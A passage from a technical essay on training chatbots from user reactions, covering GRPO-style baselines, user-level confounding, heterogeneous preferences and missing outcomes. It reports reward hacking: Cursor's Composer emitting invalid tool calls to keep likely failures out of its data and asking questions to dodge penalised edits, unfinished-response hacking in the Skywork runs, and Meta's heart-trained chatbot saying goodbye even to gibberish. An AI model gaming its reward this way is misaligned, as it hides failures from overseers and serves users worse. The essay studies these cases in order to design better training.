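Hu and colleagues report a larger benefit from using the batch's spread instead. When they trained models on 30 competition questions, GRPO reached 95% on those questions but got none right on the following year's questions, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. In a separate test where models used Python to solve competition problems, subtracting the group mean and then normalising over the batch gave an average accuracy of 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO. These experiments used automatic answer checks, which have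 no user offsets, so the benefit of global normalisation here is unrelated to users' habits.

### Groups with no variation

If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero under GRPO, Dr. GRPO and leave-one-out, and the group teaches the policy nothing. With yes-or-no rewards and a success rate of *p*, the chance that a group is informative is

1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

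| Success rate | Informative groups of eight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 5% (casual users) | 34% |
| 30% (devoted users) | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |

On the maths problems that Bay and Yearick studied, 44% of groups of eight would be uninformative. The DAPO algorithm discards such groups and samples others. Larger groups also help, but they take more compute. A prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 responses to get 95% of the signal that a very large group would give, and one with a 5% success rate needs 69.

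For simulated hearts, this means devoted users supply almost three times as many informative groups as casual users. The policy's estimates of what casual users like are therefore noisier, even if the company samples both types equally. Meta's chatbot receives about one heart per thousand messages, and at that rate more than 99% of groups would be uninformative.

Scores from a reward model rarely tie exactly, so they avoid this problem. But when all the simulated users in a group would have reacted the same way, small differences in predicted rates still produce non-zero advantages, and GRPO can enlarge errors in those predictions.

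### The claim that group advantages are biased

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that group methods underestimate advantages on hard prompts and overestimate them on easy ones. This claim covers only informative groups, so it does not contradict the derivation at the start of this section, even though the title seems to.

For a simulated casual user with a 5% heart rate and groups of eight, the group mean averaged over all groups is 5%, matching the true rate. But about two-thirds of groups contain no hearts, and the mean among the informative groups is 15%. In those groups, a response without a heart gets an average advantage of −0.145, instead of the −0.05 it would get by comparison with the true rate. A response with a heart gets +0.83 instead of +0.95, and this shortfall is again almost entirely due to the 1 − 1/*G* factor.

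Yang and colleagues state that the group baseline is unbiased when the average includes every group, even the uninformative groups that contribute nothing to the update. With every group included, a method that only subtracts the mean has the correct expected gradient apart from the factor of 1 − 1/*G*. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias among informative groups, because selecting those groups also affects the standard deviation.

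The paper also proposes a method that changes the weights of prompts according to their difficulty and the model's progress, and reports better results on five maths benchmarks. These results suggest that extra emphasis on hard prompts can speed up learning. They don't show that ordinary group updates point in the wrong direction, and the bias is unrelated to user-level confounding. If warmth has no effect on hearts, the error in the group mean is the same for warm and plain responses, so it can't favour either.

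### Groups that mix users

A group baseline removes the user offset only if every response in the group went to the same user. Training code often groups responses by prompt, so a group can include responses to different users who sent the same prompt. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on models that process very large images, points out that when an input has several versions, a group method must decide which responses belong together. A prompt also has several versions when it is combined with different users' stored memories.

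Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, analyse groups that pool users. Their example is a request to plan a day in Tokyo, which might call for museums for one user and anime shops for another. Pooling causes two errors in the advantage. The baseline is the average for all users instead of this user's average, and the spread is also that of all users. If *V* is an average reward and *σ* a standard deviation, the size of the total error is at most

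|*V*user − *V*pool| / *σ*min + |*R* − *V*user| × |*σ*user − *σ*pool| / *σ*min²

where *σ*min is a lower limit on both standard deviations. (The full formula also adds a tiny constant to each denominator to prevent division by zero.)

In the invented example, a company might pool hearts from equal numbers of devoted and casual users who sent the same prompt. With a large group, the advantages would be:

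| | Heart, own average and spread | Heart, pooled | No heart, own average and spread | No heart, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted user | +1.53 | +2.17 | −0.65 | −0.46 |
| Casual user | +4.36 | +2.17 | −0.23 | −0.46 |

Casual users give hearts much less often than devoted users, but pooling gives a heart the same advantage whichever group it comes from. Averaged over responses with and without hearts, the advantage is +0.33 for devoted users and −0.33 for casual users, so subtracting the pooled baseline does not remove the difference between users.

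Zhang and colleagues call this a structural bias, but their formula limits the error in individual advantages, not in the expected gradient. If the policy is conditioned on the user and trained on its own responses, the wrong baseline only adds noise to the gradient, because the baseline depends on the context and not on the response. The wrong spread changes how much weight each user gets, but neither error creates a false preference for warmth.

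But code that groups by prompt may also compute the probabilities without the user's memory. Then the positive advantages go mostly to warm responses and the negative ones mostly to plain responses, and they don't cancel within each type of user. The false 15-point effect returns, even though every response in the group was to the same prompt.

The safest fix is to define a group by the whole context, including the user and any stored memory. If the company has only one real outcome from each user, it can still condition the response probabilities on memory and subtract each user's predicted rate from their outcome before pooling across users. Zhang and colleagues use a running average and spread for each user. This could reduce the noise, but like any past average, it would also include the effects of earlier responses.

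## When users react differently to the same response

Comparing two responses to the same user and prompt removes whatever the user adds equally to both, but not differences in how users react. If one user enjoys warm responses and another finds them irritating, their comparisons show real effects in opposite directions.

The additive equation leaves this possibility out, so it needs another term:

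*R* = *a*(*u*) + *b*(*x*) + *q*(*x*, *y*) + *h*(*u*, *x*, *y*) + *e*

The new term *h* is the user-by-response interaction, which is how much better or worse a response suits this user than it suits users on average. Subtracting the outcomes of two responses now gives

*R*₁ − *R*₂ = [*q*(*x*, *y*₁) − *q*(*x*, *y*₂)] + [*h*(*u*, *x*, *y*₁) − *h*(*u*, *x*, *y*₂)] + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

The offsets cancel as before, but the interaction between user and response remains. Centring and group baselines don't remove it either, because they subtract only what the responses in a context share. The comparison is still right about the user who supplied it, but it may not hold for other users to whom a company applies the result.

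### The outcome scale

Even when differences in users' habits cancel in log-odds, the effect of a response can still differ between users in percentage points. If warmth raises everyone's log-odds of giving a heart by 0.5, the probability rises by 3 percentage points for a user who gives hearts 5% of the time and by 12 points for one who gives them 50% of the time.

Some dependence on scale is unavoidable. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states as a general rule for medical studies that if a treatment and a personal characteristic both affect an outcome, the treatment's effect must differ between groups on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both.

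The scale can even determine which user seems to react more. If warmth takes the first user from 5% to 10% and the second from 50% to 57%, the second gains more percentage points (7 against 5), but the first gains more in log-odds (0.75 against 0.28). *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, notes an exception for effects that are positive in one group and negative in the other. Changing the scale can't turn a gain into a loss, so users who react in opposite directions do so on every scale.

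The same paper recommends the additive scale for public health, where the absolute number of cases matters. By that reasoning, a company that wants more hearts should add up gains in percentage points.

### Whose comparisons count

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are chatty and half are hurried. Both give hearts to 30% of plain responses. Warmth raises the rate to 40% among chatty users and lowers it to 20% among hurried ones, so its average effect over all users is zero. If chatty users supply 80% of the comparisons, the average over comparisons is

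0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = +6 points

A reward model that can't distinguish the two types would score warmer responses higher, and the policy would become warmer with everyone. Both types have the same offset here, so user offsets don't contribute to the error.

Such an imbalance can arise because some people use a product more than others. In *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) describe a website with 100 users who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day experiment reaches about 150 people, two-thirds of them heavy users. After a week, nearly all the light users have visited too, but the heavy users still account for two-thirds of the visits. Heavy users therefore have more influence on the comparisons even in a longer experiment, unless the company gives each user the same total weight.

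The method of comparison can also favour one type of user. Generous users count for more, as the devoted users did earlier, when a company keeps only the pairs in which exactly one response got a heart.

Centring gives more weight to users who receive more varied responses. If a policy writes warmly to a user with probability *p*, the centred regression weights that user in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose the policy writes warmly to chatty users half the time and to hurried users only 5% of the time. The weights are then 0.25 and 0.0475. If both types send the same number of prompts, the estimated effect of warmth is +6.8 points, although the true average is zero. Dividing each type's contribution by its *p*(1 − *p*) corrects this but makes the estimate noisier.

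Economists have met the same problem when comparing siblings. In *Selection into Identification in Fixed Effects Models, with Application to Head Start*, Miller, Shenhav and Grosz point out that sibling comparisons can estimate the effect of Head Start, an American preschool programme, only from families in which some children attended and others didn't. Such families tend to be larger than average, so their results may not hold for other families. When the researchers reweighted the families to resemble the population of interest, the estimated long-term benefits were often smaller.

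### Winning more often without being better on average

Side-by-side choices add another difficulty because they show which response a user prefers but not by how much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three equally common types of reader and summaries of three lengths. The numbers show how much each type values each summary.

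| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who want detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who want brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value. But if each reader chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, readers choose it over either of the others 50.3% of the time, because two of the three reader types prefer it in each comparison. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the readers' choices therefore ranks it first. Such a model ranks responses by how often they are chosen over the alternatives in the data, so the ranking can also depend on which alternatives the company included. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

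Adding more users doesn't solve this problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if each user makes only one comparison, every training method falls short of the best average value for some populations. The worst-case loss depends on how reliably people choose what they value more. If a user who gets full value from one response and none from the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time, the paper's formula implies that any method will, for some populations, reach only about 40% of the best achievable average.

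Repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task would help, because they show how strong the preference is. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking has to detect. One of their methods needs only a constant number on average. But even on the public leaderboard Arena, users averaged fewer than three votes each in data from January 2024 (240,000 votes from 90,000 users). The proof also assumes that a user's repeated choices are independent, which is doubtful if people remember their earlier choices.

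*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead uses the time people take to choose as extra information about how strong their preferences are.

Subtracting one response's recorded outcome from the other's avoids the problem. If a company measures hearts for both responses and gives every user equal weight, the average difference is the average gain in hearts, no matter how much users disagree. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same data can still rank the responses wrongly.

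### An experiment with two kinds of judge

Disagreement between users is harder to handle when it is correlated with what they ask. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this in the experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness judgments described earlier. In their dataset, HH-RLHF, the helpfulness judgments cover ordinary requests for help and the harmlessness judgments cover attempts to draw out harmful behaviour. They used an extended version that adds a synthetic judgment for the other objective to every pair of responses.

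They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each, with equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. The sets differed in how often the kind of prompt matched the objective of the judge, from 50% (no correlation) to 100% (the original arrangement). The reward models saw the objective but not the kind of prompt. There were three designs:

- a base model that takes the objective as one more input;
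- a multihead model that represents the text without seeing the objective, then scores it with a separate output for each objective;
- an adversarial model, which adds a network that tries to guess the objective from that representation, and trains the representation to make the guess fail.

The adversarial design is meant to discard information about the kind of prompt, so the model can't use it in place of the qualities judges care about. The table gives each model's accuracy on new pairs where the prompt and objective did not match, such as a request for help judged for harmlessness.

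| Matching pairs in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Both responses in every pair had the same prompt and the same objective, so any offset from either cancelled out. Accuracy still fell as the correlation between prompt and objective rose. Pairwise data can therefore be confounded when people who ask one kind of question also want different things in an answer than other people do. When a refusal wins, the model can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of the judge's objective.

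The adversarial model was least affected by the correlation as long as the training data contained some mismatched pairs. With none, it did slightly worse than the base model. Making a tenth of the pairs mismatched raised its accuracy from 53.5% to 58.9%, more than half of the improvement from full mixing. A company may therefore gain more from collecting a few unusual combinations of user and prompt than from changing the model's design.

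An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because the adversarial model's accuracy on matching pairs rose from 66.3% to 68.4% as the correlation increased. A company that tested its reward model on held-out logs with the same correlation would conclude that the most confounded training set was the best.

The experiment is an imperfect model of real users. The synthetic judgments may be harder to predict than the original ones, since the adversarial model scored 2.6 points lower on mismatched pairs even without any correlation. The models were also given each judge's objective, while a product has to infer what its users want, which would probably make things worse.

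### Personalised GRPO

Researchers at Apple have proposed handling differences between users in the policy update. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that GRPO treats rewards from different users as interchangeable and so favours common preferences over rare ones. Their method, P-GRPO, sorts users into clusters and keeps a running mean *μ*p and standard deviation *σ*p of all past rewards in each cluster. The advantage of a response with reward *R* is

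*A*P-GRPO = (*R* − *μ*p) / *σ*p

GRPO uses the mean *μ*G and standard deviation *σ*G of the current group instead. Adding and subtracting *μ*G shows how the two are related:

*A*P-GRPO = (*σ*G / *σ*p) × *A*GRPO + (*μ*G − *μ*p) / *σ*p

P-GRPO therefore rescales the ordinary group advantage and adds a correction term. (Both methods also add a tiny constant to the denominator.)

The criticism of GRPO doesn't fit the paper's own set-up. The paper defines each GRPO group as responses sampled for one preference and one prompt, so the group mean never mixes preferences. The criticism would apply to groups that mix users.

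A numerical example in the paper has the same weakness. For three kinds of user whose responses succeed 90%, 10% and 50% of the time, it calculates average absolute GRPO advantages of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. The paper presents this as an imbalance that P-GRPO corrects. But if each kind of user forms a cluster, the cluster has the same mean and spread as a large group, so P-GRPO gives the same three numbers. Without division by the spread, the figures would be 0.18, 0.18 and 0.50, so GRPO's division reduces the relative imbalance.

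The two methods differ only when contexts within a cluster differ. In that case, the correction term restores the differences that subtracting the group mean removed. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of the devoted and casual users from the earlier example. In a large group of simulated reactions, the correction term adds 0.33 to every advantage for a devoted user and subtracts 0.33 from every advantage for a casual one. Pooling their rewards in one group leaves the same gap between them.

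Wang, Peters and colleagues describe the term as a progress signal because it is positive when a group does better than its cluster's past average. But a group can also do better because the prompt was easy or the user was generous. The term is the same for every response in the group, so it can't show which was best.

If the policy's probabilities are conditioned on the full context, the correction mostly adds noise and doesn't create a false preference for warmth. But P-GRPO keeps GRPO's division by response length, so a positive correction would favour short responses and a negative one would favour long responses.

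### P-GRPO's results on film choices

The main test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The model saw a user's age group, gender, occupation and recent films, and had to pick which of four films the user watched next. The clusters came from the three demographic facts. With an eight-billion-parameter model, P-GRPO chose correctly 65.77% of the time and GRPO 63.79%. The paper's robustness tests give higher figures for the same dataset and model, 75.66% and 71.90%, and also vary the clusters:

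| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| P-GRPO, one cluster | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| P-GRPO, users assigned at random | 72.0% | 18.4 points |
| P-GRPO, ten clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| P-GRPO, twenty clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| P-GRPO, fifty clusters | 74.1% | 26.9 points |

Assigning clusters at random removes nearly all of the gain in accuracy, so the clusters seem to matter. The evidence that P-GRPO treats users more equally is weaker. The paper notes that random clusters should work like a single cluster, because each has about the same mean and spread. Yet the run with random clusters and the run with a single cluster differ by 1 point in accuracy and by 8 points in the gap between clusters. Differences of that size may therefore be due to chance, and so may the smaller improvement with ten clusters, where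 the gap is only 1.2 points below GRPO's.

The gain in accuracy could come from either the rescaling or the correction in the formula. Testing a version that subtracts the group mean and divides by the cluster's spread could separate them, because it keeps the rescaling but drops the correction. The task also provides little evidence about user offsets, because the reward depends on whether the model identified a film the user had already chosen, and the user never reacted to the model's answer. Rewards could therefore vary with how predictable users were, but not with how generously they rated.

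### An average effect or an effect for each type

A company whose users react differently to the same response can train on the response's average effect or estimate a separate effect for each type of user. The average is the only usable target when the policy can't tell users apart. It also takes less data to estimate, because splitting the same comparisons among ten types of equal size makes the standard error of each type's estimate about three times larger.

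Shirali and colleagues add a theoretical argument for averaging. Comparisons can't identify which type of user is worst off, so a company can't rely on them to maximise that type's reward. Users' choices stay the same if a constant is added to all of one type's rewards, but this can change which type appears worst off. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards, plus or minus a constant, gives a ranking that doesn't depend on such additions. The company still has to choose the weights. It could weight users equally, or weight requests equally, which gives frequent users more influence.

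Estimating separate effects for different types of users is useful because an average can hide large gains and losses. With chatty and hurried users, no single style beats plain text on average. Writing warmly only to chatty users would gain 10 points for half of the users, or 5 points overall. If the company identified the right type only 80% of the time, the overall gain would fall to 3 points. Separate effects matter most when users react in opposite directions. If everyone likes warmth and only the strength of the reaction varies, a single policy of writing warmly to everyone can work, unless warmth makes something else worse.

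Some preferences should not shape the response even when the company can measure them. Shirali and colleagues suggest using one policy for everyone where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, if some users reward agreement with a false belief, a model trained on the effects for each type of user would learn to agree with them. Tone and length are safer to adapt, as long as the data show how each type of user reacts to different styles across different kinds of prompt.

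## When the response affects how the outcome is recorded

Even when responses are assigned at random, comparing them in the same context can mislead if the response changes what the company records. For example, Cursor's training system discarded one kind of faulty response. The model began producing that kind of response on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the data.

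A response can distort the record in three ways:

| What the response changes | Example | Type of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company records an outcome | A faulty response drops out of the training data | Selection |
| When, or in what situation, the company records it | A goodbye prompts the user to react at the end of the chat | Selection or mismeasurement |
| How high the signal is for the same benefit to the user | Flattery earns a heart without helping | Mismeasurement |

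The types come from medical statistics, where *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* sorts causal biases into confounding, selection and measurement bias. Confounding occurs when something, such as a user's habits, influences both the response and the outcome. If the policy draws its response at random given the context, none of the three distortions is confounding in this strict sense, because each one starts with the response.

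Timing can fall under either of the other types. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing studies of what causes disease, uses "selection bias" only for distortions in what enters the analysis, whether people, follow-up time or outcome events. Timing is therefore a selection problem if some responses are followed up for longer than others, and a measurement problem if a response moves the user's reaction to a moment when people are more generous.

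When the company does record an outcome, we can write the distortion as an extra term, *m*(*x*, *y*), which is whatever the response adds to the signal without serving the user better. For two responses in the same context, the difference between the outcomes is then

*R*₁ − *R*₂ = [*q*(*x*, *y*₁) − *q*(*x*, *y*₂)] + [*m*(*x*, *y*₁) − *m*(*x*, *y*₂)] + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

The user and prompt offsets cancel, but *m* doesn't, because it differs between responses. A group baseline subtracts only the group's average *m*, so a response with above-average *m* keeps an undeserved advantage.

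### Composer's broken tool calls

Composer, Cursor's coding model, often makes tool calls, such as requests to read a file or run a command. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not give it a negative reward. The team fixed this by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

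Discarding attempts that end in a broken call can distort the recorded success rate. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at one request and three succeed, a success rate of 30%. If five of the seven failures end in a broken call and are discarded, three of the remaining five attempts are successes, so the recorded success rate is 60%, even though users get no more working code than before.

A group baseline can't repair this, because the missing failures distort the baseline too. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the ten attempts get these advantages:

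| | Broken calls discarded | Broken calls kept in the baseline only | Broken calls counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Success | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Ordinary failure | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Broken call | No update | No update | −0.3 |

If broken calls are discarded, an ordinary failure receives a penalty of 0.6 and a broken call receives none. If the model can detect partway through an attempt that failure is likely, training favours ending the attempt with a broken call. Counting broken calls as failures removes this incentive.

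More generally, if a missing outcome is worth zero, the average reward is the chance of recording an outcome times the average reward among recorded outcomes. In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Discarding makes training pursue only the 0.6. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, prove this for responses that hit a length limit before they finish. They also show what happens if a team keeps the unfinished responses in the baseline but not in the update. The expected update is then

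∇*r* + (*r* − *v*) ∇ log *P*

where *r* is the average reward of the finished responses, *v* is the average over all responses and *P* is the chance of finishing. The second part pushes the policy toward finishing when finished responses do better than average. In the example its weight is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Counting every missing outcome as zero would give it a weight of 0.6, so keeping failures in the baseline alone restores only half of the push.

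### Experiments with unfinished responses

Unfinished responses to maths and coding problems are a good test of this mechanism, because an automatic check scores the answers and users' habits play no part. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares all three treatments in the table, using GRPO with sixteen responses to each maths problem. When the researchers discarded unfinished responses, accuracy rose among the finished ones, but overall accuracy fell and the share of unfinished responses grew steadily. The report calls this "a form of reward hacking". Keeping unfinished responses in the baseline gave intermediate results, and the team chose to count unfinished responses as failures.

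That choice penalises some responses that would have been correct if allowed to run longer. In the team's main run, the length limit cut off about 40% of responses at the start of training. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because more responses finished, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. That drop was temporary, and responses became longer and more accurate when the team later raised the limit.

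Zhou and colleagues had less success with counting every response. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems with PPO, which uses a second network, called a critic, to predict the baseline. Excluding unfinished responses from both the model's update and the critic's training drove the share of unfinished responses toward 100%. Including them in both made the reward collapse repeatedly. Using them to train only the critic worked best, although unfinished responses still surged near step 160.

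*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) also supports a compromise. In its coding experiments, leaving out only the unfinished responses that met further conditions, such as not being repetitive, gave more stable training than leaving out all or none. Leaving out every unfinished response worked badly in all three papers. The papers disagree about whether to count every unfinished response as a full failure. Doing so adds noise when many of the responses were heading towards a correct answer.

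Counting missing outcomes as zero also has no effect in a group where every outcome is missing, because all the responses tie. *P2TPO* (2026), which trains models to transcribe document pages, handles this case with an extra penalty. When only some outcomes are missing, the zeros are enough to penalise the responses responsible. For example, if six of eight responses transcribe a paragraph equally well and two omit it, the two get an advantage of −1.73 and the six get +0.58. Comparing only the six would give each of them an advantage of zero and leave the omissions unpenalised.

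### Clarifying questions instead of edits

Composer also learned to avoid penalties without producing faulty output. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and code it hadn't written couldn't be penalised, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, which they don't describe, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. They noticed this through monitoring and stabilised the editing rate by changing the reward function, though they don't say what they changed.

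Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good earns −0.2 on average, so asking earns more, even if the request is clear and the task is just hard. In a group with equal numbers of edits and questions, the baseline is −0.1, so every question gets an advantage of +0.1.

One possible fix is to give the question credit for the edit that eventually follows, minus a small penalty for interrupting the user. If the user's answer raises the chance of a good edit to 80%, asking is worth 0.6 minus a penalty of, say, 0.1. If the request was already clear, the answer doesn't help, and asking is worth −0.3, which is worse than editing at once. Asking then earns more than editing at once only when the answer improves the edit enough to outweigh the penalty. The company has to wait longer for the outcome and decide how large the penalty should be. It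 also has to assign a value to cases where the user never answers, or those outcomes will be missing too.

Cursor had already included the choice to show nothing in the reward for an earlier system, which suggests code as the user types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is *p* − 0.25, so the model should make one only when *p* is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users were therefore interrupted less but accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), which the acceptance rate alone wouldn't show.

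### When silence isn't a failure

How to treat a missing outcome depends on why it is missing. A broken tool call is a failure, but a user who doesn't react may be happy. Suppose a chatbot asks users whether its answer solved their problem, and satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to reply. Short answers solve the problem for 70% of users and long ones for 60%, but only 20% of users reply after a short answer, compared with 40% after a long one. Counting silence as failure gives short answers a success rate of 14% and long ones 24%, which makes the long answers look better. Dropping the silent users gives the right comparison, 70% against 60%, because satisfaction doesn't affect who replies.

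In their work on implicit feedback, Wang and colleagues treat a recorded action, such as copying a response, as the product of two hidden facts: the user liked the response, and the user was inclined to act. Their method estimates the probability of each and trains the reward model on the estimated preference.

They tested it on three datasets of known preferences by hiding some of the positive labels. Compared with treating a missing label as dislike, it raised the share of the variation in preferences that the reward model explained from 12% to 31% on HelpSteer, from 15% to 52% on UltraFeedback and from 55% to 79% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

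The method is unbiased only if the estimated probabilities are correct, and the simulated silence may be easier to model than real silence. Copying rates alone can't show both how many users like a response and how many of those users copy it. If 80% of users like a response and 5% of those copy it, the copying rate is 4%. It is also 4% if only 8% like the response and half of those copy it. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (2024) shows that when the outcome itself affects whether it is recorded, estimating the average reward requires further assumptions. One solution uses another measurement that is related to the outcome but, once the response and outcome are known, is unrelated to whether the outcome was recorded. Such a measurement may be hard to find. Reading time, for instance, might predict both satisfaction and copying.

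Companies can also predict the missing answers from other behaviour. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) reports that most users didn't reply when asked whether they had solved their problem. The team predicted these replies from signals such as clicks on "None of the above", and training on the predictions gave better results than training on the recorded replies. Requests for a human agent would have been an accurate predictor, but the team considered them causally dubious because a bad experience probably causes such requests. A policy trained on that predictor might also learn to discourage users from asking for a human.

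### Checking for missing outcomes

Missing outcomes can reverse the result of a randomised experiment. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on the MSN website that increased the number of rotating cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16. Engagement appeared to fall because some users had engaged with the larger carousel so much that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them. After correcting this, the team found that the larger carousel had increased engagement.

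The warning sign was a mismatch between the numbers of recorded users and the intended split. A company can check responses the same way. If it assigns two models equally often but records 51,000 outcomes for one and 49,000 for the other, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion times. About 6% of Microsoft's experiments fail this check. Unsound data can still pass, because the records could be missing one model's happiest users and the same number of the other's unhappiest.

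### Meta's heart-reaction study

In Meta's experiment with hearts, nearly every response had a recorded outcome, because a response without a heart counted as a negative. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of a new user's first-day messages that got hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But this compares different users, and people who give hearts freely may like the product more, so it doesn't show that earning more hearts brings people back.

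The researchers collected a million responses with their conversations and increased the share with hearts from about 0.1% to 10%, so that the reward model would have enough examples of them. They trained this model, a classifier based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, to predict which responses had hearts. In later conversations, it scored a response with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. The compared responses could come from different users and prompts, so identifying users who often give hearts would also have raised that figure.

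They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three used a weight of 0.7 on predicted helpfulness and 0.3 on predicted safety, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The classifier's prediction in the table is the change in its average score on a fixed set of prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts predicted by the classifier | – | +18% | +33% |
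| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score, which comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, fell by 16% at the highest weight. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the reply with the higher predicted score said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight answered repeated gibberish with a goodbye every time.

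Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The 95% confidence interval for the 28% rise runs from 19% to 37%, and for the 9.7% rise from 0.7% to 19%. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, but some users probably gave many of the hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger and the 9.7% rise could be due to chance.

### Users' habits or the timing of hearts

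In the classifier's training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average response. Differences between users could produce this pattern. Suppose 10% of responses go to enthusiastic users, who give hearts to 0.55% of them, while other users give hearts to 0.05%, so the overall rate is 0.1%. If enthusiastic users tend to sign off politely and so receive 30% of the responses containing "bye", then 0.2% of those responses get hearts. That is twice the overall rate, even if the word and its timing have no effect.

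Timing alone could produce the same figure, even if users did not differ. Suppose everyone gives hearts to 0.3% of the last responses in their chats and 0.05% of earlier ones, and a fifth of all responses come last. The overall rate is again 0.1%. If 60% of goodbyes come last, they also get hearts 0.2% of the time. Han and colleagues report that users in Meta's data did generally give hearts as a closing note.

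A chatbot's goodbye and a user's heart can occur together for two reasons, depending on who says goodbye first. If the user has already written "thanks, bye", the prompt leads to both. This is confounding by the prompt, and comparing responses to that same prompt would remove it. But if the chatbot says goodbye first and the user then ends the chat with a heart, the response created the situation that led to the heart. Comparing responses for the same user and prompt doesn't remove this effect.

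Because Meta assigned users at random, their habits can't explain the 28% rise. The classifier could still have learned some false preferences from those habits, but such preferences wouldn't have produced extra hearts in the randomised test. Most of the predicted 33% rise appeared, so users' habits probably weren't the main source of what the classifier had learned overall. The shortfall could be due to those habits, excessive optimisation or chance. The test can't separate the effects of timing and tone, because both can increase the number of hearts users actually give.

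Goodbyes containing the word "bye" explain little of the rise. Their share of all responses rose by about 2 percentage points, and if they received hearts at twice the usual rate, this would raise total hearts by only about 2%. Tone must explain much of the rest, unless other ways of closing a chat, such as "have a wonderful day", also received many hearts. The published data don't show how much of the classifier's preference for goodbyes came from users' habits and how much from timing.

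Han and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can learn to rank responses from single reactions. They took pairs from a public dataset, kept one response from each and labelled it by whether annotators had preferred it. A classifier trained on these labels ranked new pairs only about 3% less accurately than a standard pairwise model. The result is encouraging for single labels, but it doesn't test the effect of user differences, because each label came from comparing two responses to the same prompt.

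As with warmth, picking the best of four responses, as Meta did, does not correct the classifier's bias toward goodbyes, and neither does subtracting a group baseline. This is true whether the bias came from users' habits or from timing.

### Fixing the measurement window

The usual fix for a timing problem is to follow every response for the same length of time. Suppose developers remove 5% of a model's surviving edits every hour, regardless of quality. One model finishes almost immediately, and another works in the background for four hours. If the company checks five hours after the request, 77% of the quick model's edits (0.95⁵) and 95% of the slow model's edits survive, because developers have had only an hour to remove the slow model's edits. Checking each model's edits five hours after they appear gives 77% for both.

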